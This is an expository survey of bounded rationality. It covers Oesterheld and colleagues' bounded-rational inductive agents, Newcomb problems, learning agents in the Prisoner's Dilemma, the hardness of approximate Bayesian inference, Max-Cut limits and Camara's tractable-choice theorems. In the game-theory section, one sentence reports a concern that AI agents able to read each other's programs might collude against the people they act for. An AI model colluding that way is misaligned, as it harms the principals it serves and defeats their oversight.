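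Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money. An agent that prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P might pay a little for each swap until it is back where it started, with less money. A BRIA that can always walk away with 0.5 will earn at least 0.5 a round on average in the long run. It may still fall for such schemes infinitely often, and its total losses may grow without limit, but its average loss per round goes to zero.

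For unpredictable payoffs, Oesterheld and colleagues use a definition of randomness that depends on computing power. A sequence of payoffs is random with means μ_t if no method that runs within a given time limit can select, in advance, infinitely many rounds on which the average payoff differs from the average of μ_t. The method may use whatever information the agent has. For example, if an option's description mentions that the trillionth digit of pi is 2, a bet on that digit is no longer random.

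If one option in each round has payoffs that are random in this sense, and the agent can quickly calculate their means μ_t, a BRIA earns at least the average of these means in the long run. The payoffs have to be random for a method with as much computing power as the agent, which has slightly more than its hypotheses. An agent that could predict some of the digits of pi might test the betting hypothesis only in rounds where the digit is 0, and then reject it because the payoffs fell short of what it promised.

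This explains the choice of the 2^t-th digit, which known methods take far too long to compute. The theorem shows only what a BRIA will learn if no faster method can predict such digits.

A similar theorem covers truly random payoffs. When the agent chooses among lotteries whose expected rewards it can quickly calculate, it learns to choose the one with the highest expected reward in almost every round. The theorem needs no axioms about preferences, because hypotheses that recommend maximising expected reward earn, on average, the rewards they predict.

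### An offer that depends on the answer

The classical theory fails in a different way when an option's value depends on what the agent chooses. In Oesterheld and colleagues' Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same decision, chooses the certain 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent must choose between a certain 0.5 and another option, which is worth 1 if the agent's program will choose the 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always chooses the better option and does not randomise would know what its program will choose. If the program will choose the 0.5, the other option is better, so the agent chooses that. If the program will choose the other option, the 0.5 is better, so the agent chooses the 0.5. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist.

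A BRIA that faces this offer repeatedly avoids this problem. The hypothesis that recommends the certain option and promises 0.5 is always accurate, so the agent must average at least 0.5 a round in the long run. The other option yields nothing whenever the agent chooses it, so the agent must take the 0.5 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. A hypothesis that recommends the other option and promises 1 falls short of its promise by 1 in every test.

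Whenever the agent takes the 0.5, the option it turned down was worth 1, and by the standard of regret the agent does badly in every round. But no agent with a predictable program could collect that 1, because choosing the option makes it worthless. I think the BRIA standard is clearly better here, since it compares the agent's rewards with rewards it could have received.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose an opaque box contains 0.8 if a reliable predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box always contains 0.1, and the agent may take one or both. A hypothesis that recommends taking only the opaque box and promises 0.8 is accurate, because following it yields 0.8. If a hypothesis recommends taking both and promises 0.9, following it yields only 0.1. A BRIA therefore learns to take only the opaque box.

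This agrees with evidential decision theory, which judges an option by what the agent should expect given that it chooses that option. Causal decision theorists would take both boxes, since that always adds 0.1. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, decision theorists have not produced a formal account of how to assign the probabilities that evidential decision theory needs in such problems. A BRIA does not need these probabilities, because it learns from the rewards it receives.

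The result depends on the predictor foreseeing the agent's tests as well as its usual choices. If the predictor knew only that the agent usually takes one box, a test of taking both would find 0.9. The reward would then be at least what the hypothesis predicted, so the agent could not reject the hypothesis forever. Garrabrant's exploring agent lost most of its bonus this way.

### Two agents in a game

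When two BRIAs play against each other, each one's rewards depend on what the other has learned. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player is better off defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate. Suppose each player receives the following rewards:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
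| Defect | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any two BRIAs each average at least this much in the long run if their hypotheses include the simplest rules, such as "always defect". They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives each player more than 0.2, there is a pair of BRIAs whose play comes arbitrarily close to it. They call this a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games, and a corresponding result holds for every two-player game.

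Mutual cooperation is one such pattern. To produce it, the proof constructs two agents that cooperate in most rounds and always estimate a reward of 0.3. A shared random process selects a small fraction of rounds in which one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.3 while the other defects. No hypothesis can earn more than 0.2 in these tests, so each one's record falls by at least 0.1 per test and goes to minus infinity. The agents can therefore keep rejecting every hypothesis that promises more than 0.3, including "always defect" with a promise of 0.9. They also do not overestimate, because they earn about 0.6 a round.

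Regret minimisers necessarily learn to defect in this game. In the usual folk theorems, players cooperate because they expect the other player to retaliate later if they defect, but BRIAs consider only the current round.

However, the theorem also allows outcomes other than consistent mutual cooperation. Two BRIAs could defect in 97.5% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, which gives them 0.21 each. Or one could always cooperate while the other defects in 60% of rounds, which gives the first 0.24 and the second 0.78. The proof also relies on the agents coordinating their tests, which separately designed agents might not do.

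Oesterheld told Filan that two exact copies of the same auction would learn to cooperate, because they always make the same choice. A hypothesis that recommends defecting therefore never earns more than 0.2. But if the agents have slightly different information, such as different views of a wall, a hypothesis could base its recommendation on the colour of one spot. An agent following it could then sometimes defect while the other cooperated, and cooperation would break down. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He was still unsure whether cooperation could arise without fine-tuning.

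*infra bayesian haggling* describes a different theory of learning that aims to narrow down the outcomes. In a two-player game, it typically leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. This would exclude 0.21 each, since both players prefer mutual cooperation, but it would not by itself exclude 0.24 and 0.78. The argument that a learning algorithm would reach such outcomes is still informal.

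Cooperation between players can harm other people. If the players are two shops, cooperating may mean keeping prices high at their customers' expense. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises a similar concern that AI agents able to read each other's programs might collude against the people they act for.

### Decisions with later consequences

Considering only the current round can reduce an agent's total reward. For example, the neighbour's help is worth 0.8 to the agent, but the neighbour helps only if the agent helped the week before, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.2. One hypothesis recommends never helping, and promises 0.8 in weeks when the neighbour's help is due and 0 in other weeks. An agent that follows this recommendation always receives the promised reward. A BRIA therefore has to stop helping in all but a vanishing fraction of weeks, and it ends up with about 0 a week instead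 of the 0.6 it would get by always helping. (Shifting and rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 does not affect this argument.) Regret minimisation leads to the same result here, so judging agents only by the rewards they receive does not solve the problem.

If a task has a natural end, the agent can treat the whole task as one decision and choose a complete plan for it. For tasks without an end, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could promise a discounted total of future rewards, in which a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one round later and 0.81 if two rounds later. The auction would pay the winner gradually as the rewards came in. But a hypothesis with a good plan for the next 100 rounds would have to bid less than the plan was worth, because another hypothesis might win an auction halfway through and ruin it.

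*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a note based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, considers letting a bidder buy a sequence of actions at once. The auction then needs a rule for what happens if another bidder offers more partway through. If the sequence's owner can refuse to sell, a bidder that was rich at the start can buy long sequences cheaply and use the income to keep better bidders out.

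Forcing the owner to sell causes a different problem. Suppose an action on day 1 leads to a coin toss on day 2, and on day 3 the action pays 15 after heads or 5 after tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder should pay up to 10 for its contract. But another bidder, the "hyena", can wait for the toss, buy the contract for 11 after heads, and not buy it after tails. The sensible bidder then receives 11 or 5, an average of 8, and will pay no more than that. An action that pays 9 for certain would then win the auction, even though it is worse for the agent.

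The sensible bidder could protect itself by demanding 15 after heads. It would then have to keep track of the coin, although only the average mattered when it chose the action. The note suggests a separate prediction market to supply such information, but warns that tying it too closely to the auction could bring back the problem of options the agent never tests. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that auctions for combinations of decisions might help an agent optimise across several decisions, but do not develop the idea.

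### Choosing the hypotheses

How well a BRIA performs depends on its set of hypotheses. If the only hypothesis in the repeated bet on pi is the one that recommends the certain payment, the agent may accept 0.3 forever and still meet both conditions. Adding hypotheses makes this less likely but requires more computing and testing. The designer also has to order the hypotheses, and with allowances like those above, a good one far down the list may receive too little money to affect the agent's choices in any realistic amount of time. As with regret minimisation, though, the designer need not know in advance which hypothesis is best.

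The criterion also requires much less of the agent's estimates than logical induction requires of prices. A BRIA estimates only the reward for the option it chooses, and that estimate may be far too low. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents kept estimating 0.3 while earning 0.6. A BRIA's estimates also need not be consistent with one another in the way probabilities are, and it is an open question whether a stronger criterion could require this.

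Suppose a BRIA plays a game that rewards accurate prices, and each day it must price a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. It learns to say 50 cents on almost every day. But it also has to keep testing hypotheses that recommend other prices, so it will say $1 infinitely often, at longer and longer intervals. A logical inductor's prices for unpredictable digits of pi, by contrast, settle near the right value and stay there. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that it might be possible to construct BRIAs from logical inductors that make some of their choices pseudo-randomly.

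## How close to the Bayesian optimum a feasible rule can be guaranteed to come

The guarantee for a BRIA compares it with hypotheses that run within a time limit, and the regret bound for Exp4 compares an agent with its advisers. Neither guarantee limits how far the agent falls short of an ideal Bayesian agent with the same evidence, since all the hypotheses or advisers may fall short too. Anyone who keeps the Bayesian ideal as a standard would want a fast rule that always earns at least, say, 90% of what the ideal agent would. Whether such a rule exists depends on the kind of problem, and for some kinds no fast rule can guarantee more than the agent would get by ignoring its evidence.

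### Probabilities that are hard to compute

An agent that is unsure about 300 yes-or-no facts cannot list all 2^300 possible states, but it can often store its beliefs compactly in a Bayesian network. The network has an arrow from one fact to another if the first directly influences the second, and the arrows never form a loop. Each fact has a table of its probabilities given the facts that point to it, and multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state. If at most three arrows point to any fact, each table needs at most eight rows, so 2,400 numbers are enough.

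Inference in a network means calculating the probability of some facts given others that the agent has observed. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode a logical formula, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. For a formula with 300 true-or-false variables, each variable becomes a fair coin toss, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a further fact whose table contains only zeros and ones. The fact representing the whole formula then has probability k/2^300, where k is the number of ways to make the formula true. An agent that could calculate this probability could tell whether the formula can be true, which is the satisfiability problem, one of the hardest in NP.

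Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Suppose a fast method could calculate any conditional probability with an additive error below 0.5. The agent uses it to estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is more than 0.5, the real probability is above 0, so the formula can be true with the first variable true. If the estimate is 0.5 or less, the real probability is below 1, so the formula can be true with the first variable false. The agent fixes the variable accordingly and moves on to the next one. After 300 estimates it has a complete set of values. It can quickly check whether they make the formula true, and if they don't, no other values will.

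An error just under 0.5 is a very poor standard, since an agent that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. Random simulation doesn't help in general either. Dagum and Luby showed that a fast randomised method meeting even this standard could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, which most researchers think is impossible.

These results are about probabilities, but an agent only has to choose an action. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella may not need to know whether the chance of rain is 60% or 90%. If choosing well were easier than inferring the probabilities, the intractability of inference would not matter.

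### Reading a report

In Liu's model, the possible states, their prior probabilities, the actions and the payoffs are all fixed, and there can be as few as two states and two actions. The agent receives a signal, which is a string of symbols produced by a program from the true state and some random bits. The agent knows exactly what the program is.

Suppose an investor must buy or sell shares in a firm that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Buying is right if the firm is strong, and selling if it is weak. The right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 1/4. The investor reads the firm's annual report before deciding, and knows how the firm's accounting, its managers' choices and its auditors turn its true condition into a report.

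To apply Bayes' rule, the investor needs the probability of this report for a strong firm and for a weak one. Each probability is the fraction of random bit strings that would lead to this report. Running the process forward once is easy, but with 300 random bits there are 2^300 strings to check. For Liu, the length of the problem is the combined length of the process's description and the report.

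### Choosing exactly right

If one action is best in every state, the investor can take it without reading the report. Liu proves that, if P and PP differ, this is the only case in which a tractable rule makes the Bayes-optimal choice for every process. PP is a class of problems about majorities, such as whether a formula is true for more than half of the possible assignments of values to its variables.

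A simple process shows the connection. It draws random values for the variables of a formula. If they make the formula true, it issues a green report for a strong firm and a red one for a weak firm. If they make the formula false, it swaps the colours. Let z be the fraction of all sets of values that make the formula true. A strong firm then gets a green report with probability z and a weak firm with probability 1 − z, so after a green report

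P(strong | green) = ½z / (½z + ½(1 − z)) = z.

The investor should buy if z is above one half and sell if it is below, so choosing correctly requires answering the majority question. Liu's construction also rules out ties. There are only two possible reports, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of reports.

The assumption that P and PP differ is safe, because PP contains NP, so P and PP must differ if P and NP do. It is also necessary, because if P and PP were equal, the investor could quickly compare the payoffs of buying and selling after any report.

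The investor in this example, however, loses very little by being unable to choose perfectly. After a green report, the wrong action costs the investor ¾ × |2z − 1|, which is only 0.00015 if z is 0.5001. Where z is far from one half, the investor will find the right action by trying a few thousand random sets of values.

### A guarantee after every signal

A natural next step is to accept a fraction c of the best expected payoff, but to insist on it after every signal that could occur. Ignoring the signal and always taking action d guarantees the fraction that d achieves in its worst state. The best such fraction is

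max over actions d of [min over states s of u(d, s) / M(s)],

where M(s) is the highest payoff available in state s. For the investor, buying and selling each have a worst case of 1/4, so ignoring the report guarantees 25%. Liu proves that if P and NP differ, no tractable deterministic rule can guarantee any more than this. A guarantee of 26% is already out of reach.

To see why, take two formulas, F and G, with the same variables. The process draws random values for the variables and adds a warning to the report if the firm is strong and the values make F true, or if the firm is weak and they make G true. If F can be true and G can't, a warning proves that the firm is strong. Selling would then earn only 25% of the best payoff, so a rule that guarantees 26% must buy. So if the rule sells after a warning, we know that if F can be true, G can too. Anyone looking for a formula that can be true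 can therefore safely discard F and keep G. If the rule buys, they can discard G and keep F by the same reasoning.

Such a rule would solve the satisfiability problem. Let F be a given formula with its first variable set to true, and G the same formula with that variable set to false. The rule's choice between F and G determines which to discard, and the same step is then applied to the remaining formula for each of the other variables. With 300 variables, 300 uses of the rule leave a single set of values to check.

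The investor can raise the guarantee from 25% to 62.5% of the best expected payoff by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to buy or sell, whatever the report. The expected payoff is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 0.625 in both states. But Liu shows that doing better than the best lottery that ignores the report is also intractable, under a similar assumption about randomised algorithms.

The proof depends on requiring a good choice after every possible report, however unlikely. If only one of the 2^300 sets of values makes F true and none makes G true, the warning appears about once in 4 × 10^90 reports, so what the investor would do after seeing it hardly matters.

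### A guarantee on average

Averaging over the reports that might come in removes that objection, since very rare reports then count for almost nothing. The best fixed action earns the investor 0.625 on average, and an investor who always knew the firm's condition would earn 1. Since no report can do better than reveal the condition, always buying guarantees at least 62.5% of the best average payoff. In general, ignoring the signal guarantees the fraction

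(best expected payoff of a fixed action) / (expected payoff with full information).

Liu proves that no tractable rule can guarantee more than this either. The proof uses the Statistical Difference problem, which is to decide whether two random processes, X and Y, produce almost entirely different outputs or almost indistinguishable ones, given that one of these is true. Suppose a strong firm's report is an output of X and a weak firm's is an output of Y. If the outputs are almost entirely different, the ideal investor earns nearly 1, so a rule that guaranteed 70% of the ideal investor's earnings would earn nearly 0.7 or more. If the outputs are almost indistinguishable, no rule can earn noticeably more than 0.625. Anyone with such a rule could therefore tell the two cases apart by simulating a few thousand firms and seeing what the rule earns.

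This result assumes that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve Statistical Difference and the other problems in a class called SZK (in the usual notation, BPP ≠ SZK). This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, so it is more likely to be false, but most computer scientists believe it. The security of several cryptosystems also depends on the difficulty of problems in SZK.

The limit is still 62.5% if the rule can use random numbers, even if it may fall below its guarantee in 99% of runs. If one ran such a rule with 219 different sets of random numbers, then with probability at least 8/9 at least one set would meet the guarantee. One could then use simulated firms to find that set, and the same argument applies.

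Now suppose the investor can also buy a fund that pays 0.7 whether the firm is strong or weak. Buying the fund is not the best action in either state, but having the option raises what the investor can get without reading the report.

| What the rule must achieve | Assumption | Highest feasible guarantee without the fund | With the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best choice after every report | P ≠ PP | Not feasible | Not feasible |
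| A fraction of the best payoff after every report | P ≠ NP | 25% | 70% |
| A fraction of the best average payoff | BPP ≠ SZK | 62.5% | 70% |
| The same fraction, with random numbers and occasional failure | BPP ≠ SZK | 62.5% | 70% |

The percentages depend on where utility is set to zero, as approximation ratios always do. The main result holds for any choice of zero: the limit is what the agent can guarantee without looking at the signal. The fund therefore improves the guarantee without making reports easier to read. A good hedge may be worth more than further analysis to an agent that cannot interpret its evidence.

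### When few signals are possible

The proof for average payoffs uses processes with an enormous number of possible reports, so that an investor who has simulated a million of them will probably never have seen the one that arrives. When only a few reports are possible, Liu shows that simulation works well:

1. For each state, run the process N times and record the signals.
2. Treat the frequency of each signal in a state as its probability in that state.
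3. When the real signal arrives, take the action with the highest expected payoff according to these frequencies. If the signal never came up in the simulations, take a fixed fallback action.

This rule achieves a fraction c of the best average payoff, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ 2U²C / ((1 − c)²V²) × (K ln|A| + ln(2/δ)).

Here U is the highest possible payoff, C is the sum of the squared prior probabilities, V is the expected payoff of the best fixed action, K is the number of possible signals and |A| is the number of actions. For the investor without the fund, U = 1, C = ¼ + ¼ = ½, V = 0.625, |A| = 2 and, with two possible reports, K = 2. For a 90% target and 95% confidence, the first factor is 1 / (0.01 × 0.390625) = 256 and the second is 2 × 0.693 + 3.689 = 5.075, so the investor needs about 1,300 simulated reports per state.

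The formula comes from comparing whole policies. With two reports and two actions, there are four policies, such as "buy after green and sell after red". With 1,300 draws per state, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimated average payoffs of all four are within 0.03125 of their true values. When they are, the policy with the highest estimate earns at most 0.0625 less than the best policy. Since the best policy earns at least 0.625, this loss is at most 10% of its payoff.

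| Possible reports | Target | Draws per state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1,300 |
| 2 | 99% | 130,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 178,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 177 million |
| 2^300 | 90% | 4 × 10^92 |

The method handles both of the difficult two-report processes described earlier. When green reports from strong and weak firms are almost equally common, the simulations may favour the wrong action, but the mistake barely lowers the investor's average payoff. When a warning is extremely rare, the simulations will miss it, but this also has little effect on the average payoff. If the agent accepts a small average loss and a small chance of failure, the problem can be intractable only when the number of possible signals is very large.

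Liu also proves that, in a similar two-state problem, no method that relies on a fixed set of simulated signals can succeed with substantially fewer draws. A simulation can always produce a misleading sample, so it cannot provide a guarantee without exceptions. It is an open question whether a deterministic rule could do as well when few signals are possible.

### Dividing people into two teams

In Liu's model, no feasible rule can be guaranteed to do better than ignoring the evidence. In other problems, the limit lies between a blind choice and the optimum. The best-known example is Max-Cut, which a manager faces when dividing 300 staff into two teams to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. The manager knows who quarrels with whom, so there is no uncertainty, but there are 2^299 possible divisions. Assigning each person by a coin toss separates half of the quarrelling pairs on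 average, so it guarantees an average result of at least 50% of the optimum.

In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a much better method. It first gives each person an arrow of length one in a space with many dimensions. A quarrelling pair whose arrows are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Fast algorithms can find arrows whose total score is as close as desired to the highest possible. The highest possible total is at least the number of pairs that the best division separates, because any division can be represented by pointing one group's arrows in one direction and the other group's in the opposite direction.

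The method then cuts the space in two at random through the point where the arrows start, and each side becomes a team. This separates a pair with probability θ/180°. The ratio of that probability to the pair's score,

(θ/180°) / ((1 − cos θ)/2),

is never below about 0.878, a value it reaches at about 134°. So the division separates, on average, at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best one.

If three people all quarrel with one another, for example, their arrows end up 120° apart. Each pair scores 0.75, for a total of 2.25. The random cut separates each pair with probability 2/3, so it separates two pairs on average, which is the most any division can separate.

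For decades nobody knew whether a fast method could guarantee more than 87.8%. As late as 2026, the best established result was that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 94.1%, is NP-hard, according to Fei, Minzer and Wang's *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). Subhash Khot and colleagues had shown that 87.8% would be the limit if a conjecture Khot proposed in 2002 was true.

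The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. If some solution obeys every rule, finding it is easy. An algorithm can pick a value for one variable, follow the rules from variable to variable, and try another value if this leads to a contradiction. But if even the best solution breaks a few rules, following them spreads errors through the puzzle. Under the conjecture, for any small ε there is a number of possible values at which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some solution obeys a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles in which no solution obeys more than a fraction ε. For ε = 0.01, these fractions are 99% and 1%.

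In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, certified by the proof checker Lean (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the release also contained hardness proofs for Max-Cut that do not need the conjecture. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee 88% for Max-Cut. Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that the conjecture also implies a result for every problem of satisfying as many constraints of a given kind as possible. The best feasible guarantee for each comes from a method of the same general type as Goemans and Williamson's (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, 2026).

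The limits vary greatly from problem to problem. Fei and colleagues prove a much harsher one for colouring networks, of which exam timetabling is a familiar version. Suppose a school can fit all its exams into three time slots without making any student sit two at once. If P and NP differ, no fast method can always find a timetable with three slots, a thousand slots or any other fixed number. An agent that relaxes its standard therefore cannot assume that the solutions it finds easily will be nearly as good as the best one.

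### Problems with helpful structure

All these limits concern the worst case, and the problems an agent meets may be easier. Goemans and Williamson's method, for example, may usually lose less than 12%, despite the limit of 87.8%.

Suppose the firm's report consists of 300 independent test results, each correct with probability 0.7. The investor only has to count the favourable results, even though there are 2^300 possible reports, far too many to simulate. Buying is better if more than 150 results are favourable, and selling is better if fewer are. The investor can also calculate the exact probability that the firm is strong, because each favourable result multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each unfavourable one divides them by 7/3.

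Inference in Bayesian networks can be easy for similar reasons. If the 300 facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the agent can work along it with one small calculation per link. Randomness in the probability tables also helps. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, found that approximate inference is hard only if probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero. Huggins describes their fast randomised method for networks without such probabilities. It requires that changing the facts an outcome directly depends on never multiplies the outcome's probability by too large a factor. If an alarm's probability of sounding ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 depending on its causes, the factor for that outcome is 3. The "and" and "or" tables that encode a formula contain zeros, so they have no finite factor. An agent may therefore find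 a noisy world easier to reason about than one that follows strict but complicated rules.

In Max-Cut, if some division separates every quarrelling pair, the manager can find it easily by putting one person in a team and working outwards. Other kinds of structure help much less. If nobody quarrels with more than d people, Buhai and colleagues can improve on 87.8%, but only by an amount proportional to 1/(d log d). They also prove that the gain is at most proportional to (log d)²/d, which is not much larger. According to *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* (2026), a fast method can beat 87.8% if the network contains a large group of people who have no quarrels with one another. However, knowing that the staff could be divided into three such groups does not remove the limit.

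As with the travelling salesman's tour, an upper limit on the optimum can show how well an agent has done on a particular problem. If the arrows score a total of 1,000, no division can separate more than 1,000 pairs, so a manager's division that separates 970 is within 3% of the best, whatever the worst-case guarantee is. An investor can also estimate a rule's average payoff by testing it on simulated firms. If the rule earns 0.95, it is within 5% of the ideal, because no one can earn more than 1. But if it earns only 0.625, the investor may be unable to tell whether the reports contain nothing useful or everything in a form too hard to read. For some processes, telling these two cases apart is the Statistical Difference problem.

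Worst-case limits don't show how often hard cases arise, and Liu suggests studying average cases to find out. The limits are more relevant to an agent whose evidence comes from an opponent than to one studying the weather. A firm in trouble may have good reason to publish a report that investors can't interpret, while natural processes don't deliberately hide the state of the world in a logical formula. For every tractable rule there is some process on which it falls short of any guarantee above the limit, but Liu leaves open when the sender of a signal could find and exploit such a process.

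### Hardness assumptions can fail

Each of these limits is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, and researchers refuted two well-known hardness assumptions in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and many researchers assumed that no method could reduce the exponent. They also assumed that the exponent of 3 could not be reduced for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute both assumptions with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered, which reduces the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

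The practical gain is tiny, since for a billion numbers n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n². Both problems were already tractable, so the result does not affect P ≠ NP. The two assumptions failed together for a reason that applies to hardness results generally. Researchers had shown that a faster algorithm for a problem about triangles in networks would also speed up 3SUM and the shortest-route problem. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many came to regard it as "one of the most reliably hard problems in ...". When a faster algorithm was found for a suitable version of the triangle problem, the same proofs showed how to solve the other two problems faster. In the same way, a fast rule that guaranteed the investor 26% after every report would also provide a fast algorithm for the travelling salesman problem and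 everything else in NP.

Other recent results support the usual assumptions. The Unique Games Conjecture, which some experts had doubted, turned out to be true. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ, as Aaronson recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Researchers had regarded this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP since the 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP itself. That question may take much longer, and according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), nobody should expect AI to settle it soon.

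The 62.5% limit on the investor's average payoff is the most vulnerable of these results, because a fast randomised algorithm for Statistical Difference would refute the assumption behind it even if P and NP differ. In that case, the 25% limit for guarantees after every report and the 87.8% limit for Max-Cut would still hold.

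## Whether approximate choices should obey the expected utility axioms

An agent that cannot guarantee a good approximation to the best choice might still make choices that obey the expected utility axioms. It would then act as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function, even if that function only roughly matched what it cares about. Many economists consider this kind of consistency the minimum that rationality requires, but it can have serious drawbacks for an agent with limited computing power.

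### The sure-loss argument

A common defence of the axioms is that a trader can take money from anyone who violates them. An agent that violates transitivity, for example by preferring P to Q, Q to R and R to P, may pay for one swap after another until it has its original option back but less money.

A trader can exploit violations of independence in a similar way. Someone with the majority preferences in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Suppose this person holds a ticket that pays 3,000 if a card drawn from a pack is a heart. For a fee of 1, the trader offers to replace it with a ticket that gives an 80% chance of 4,000 if the card is a heart. That is a 20% chance overall, so the person accepts. If the card is not a heart, they have lost the fee. If it is a heart, the trader offers a certain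 3,000 in place of the 80% chance, for another fee of 1. The person accepts again and ends up with 2,998. Whatever the card, they would have been better off keeping the first ticket.

An agent that foresaw the second swap could refuse the first. But this requires thinking ahead about every offer a trader might make, which is hard for a bounded agent.

The argument is weaker for completeness. Suppose an agent cannot rank a painting against either €100 or €101. Its preferences allow it to swap €101 for the painting and then the painting for €100, but don't require it to.

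The money-pump argument fails for continuity. Suppose an agent puts safety first and uses money only to break ties. It would give up all its savings to reduce its risk of death by one in a trillion. That seems excessive, but the agent gets something it ranks higher in return, and no series of such trades can bring it back to where it started with less money.

### Many choices at once

These arguments concern preferences between two options at a time, whereas bounded agents have most trouble with large menus. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, studies agents that have many choices to make at once, such as a shopper in a supermarket or an investor with dozens of assets. (In 2026 Camara still listed the paper as a working paper, under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.)

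An outcome is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ between 0 and 1, one for each choice, for example the incomes from n assets. The agent picks one option for each choice, and an option can be a lottery. All the lotteries can depend on the same random event, so one asset may pay exactly when another doesn't. With 100 choices and two options for each, the menu lists 200 options, which can be combined in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30.

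A choice rule specifies what the agent picks from every such menu and from every pair of complete lotteries. Camara assumes that a Turing machine carries out the rule and calls the rule tractable if the machine runs in polynomial time. The rule obeys the axioms if it maximises the expectation of the same continuous utility function u on every menu. This function need not represent what the agent cares about.

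Both conditions apply to the whole collection of menus. For any finite list of menus, a machine could just store the best answers.

### Deciding each matter separately

Camara's first theorem concerns rules that treat the choices symmetrically, so that swapping the labels of two assets makes no difference. If P and NP differ, every symmetric, tractable rule that obeys the axioms has a utility function of the form

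u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

An agent with this utility function can make each choice separately, because its choice about one asset doesn't affect the value of another. This is called narrow choice bracketing. For 100 choices with two options each, it requires only 200 evaluations.

The theorem is true because interactions between choices can encode hard problems. Suppose a caterer has 300 yes-or-no decisions to make about a dinner. Each guest has two wishes, such as "no nuts" and "fish to start", and is satisfied if the caterer grants at least one of them. A guest picked at random will review the meal. Each decision is a lottery that pays 1 if it grants one of the reviewer's wishes, and the caterer wants the highest of the 300 payoffs to be 1. To maximise the chance of this, the caterer must satisfy as many guests as possible. This is the NP-hard problem MAX 2-SAT, with the guests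 as clauses of a logical formula.

Camara proves that every symmetric utility function that is not a sum of this kind can encode either MAX 2-SAT or a similar NP-hard problem. The consequences are drastic for an investor who cares only about total income. If two assets pay 0 or 1 and utility is the square root of the total, then

√(0 + 0) + √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41, but √(0 + 1) + √(1 + 0) = 2.

The two results would be equal if utility were a sum of separate terms. For an investor who cares only about total income, they are always equal only if utility increases linearly with income. So if such an investor always maximises expected utility, they must be indifferent to risk, unless P = NP.

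Camara argues in *Tractable Choice* that the results can apply to people even if people are not Turing machines, because they require only that people cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly. If someone could reliably make the choices that the theorem rules out, we could use those choices to solve such problems.

### Dynamic choice bracketing

Without symmetry, an agent can take some interactions into account. Suppose an agent must choose between Los Angeles and Chicago and decide whether to buy each of 40 products. Snow boots are more useful in Chicago and petrol in Los Angeles, but once the agent has settled on a city, it can judge each product separately. It can therefore work out the best purchases for each city in 2 × 40 × 2 = 160 evaluations and then compare the two plans, whereas checking every combination would take more than two trillion evaluations.

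Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. The agent goes through its choices in some order and works out the best option for each as a function of a few choices it has not yet settled. As it settles those, it fills in the earlier answers.

To specify how much interaction is feasible, Camara represents each choice as a point and links two points if utility cannot be split into one part that ignores the first choice and another that ignores the second. The Hadwiger number is the largest number of points, every two of them linked, that can be left after deleting points and merging linked points, where a merged point keeps the links of both. It is 2 in the example of the two cities, however many products there are. If an agent makes 100 choices and every two of them interact, it is 100.

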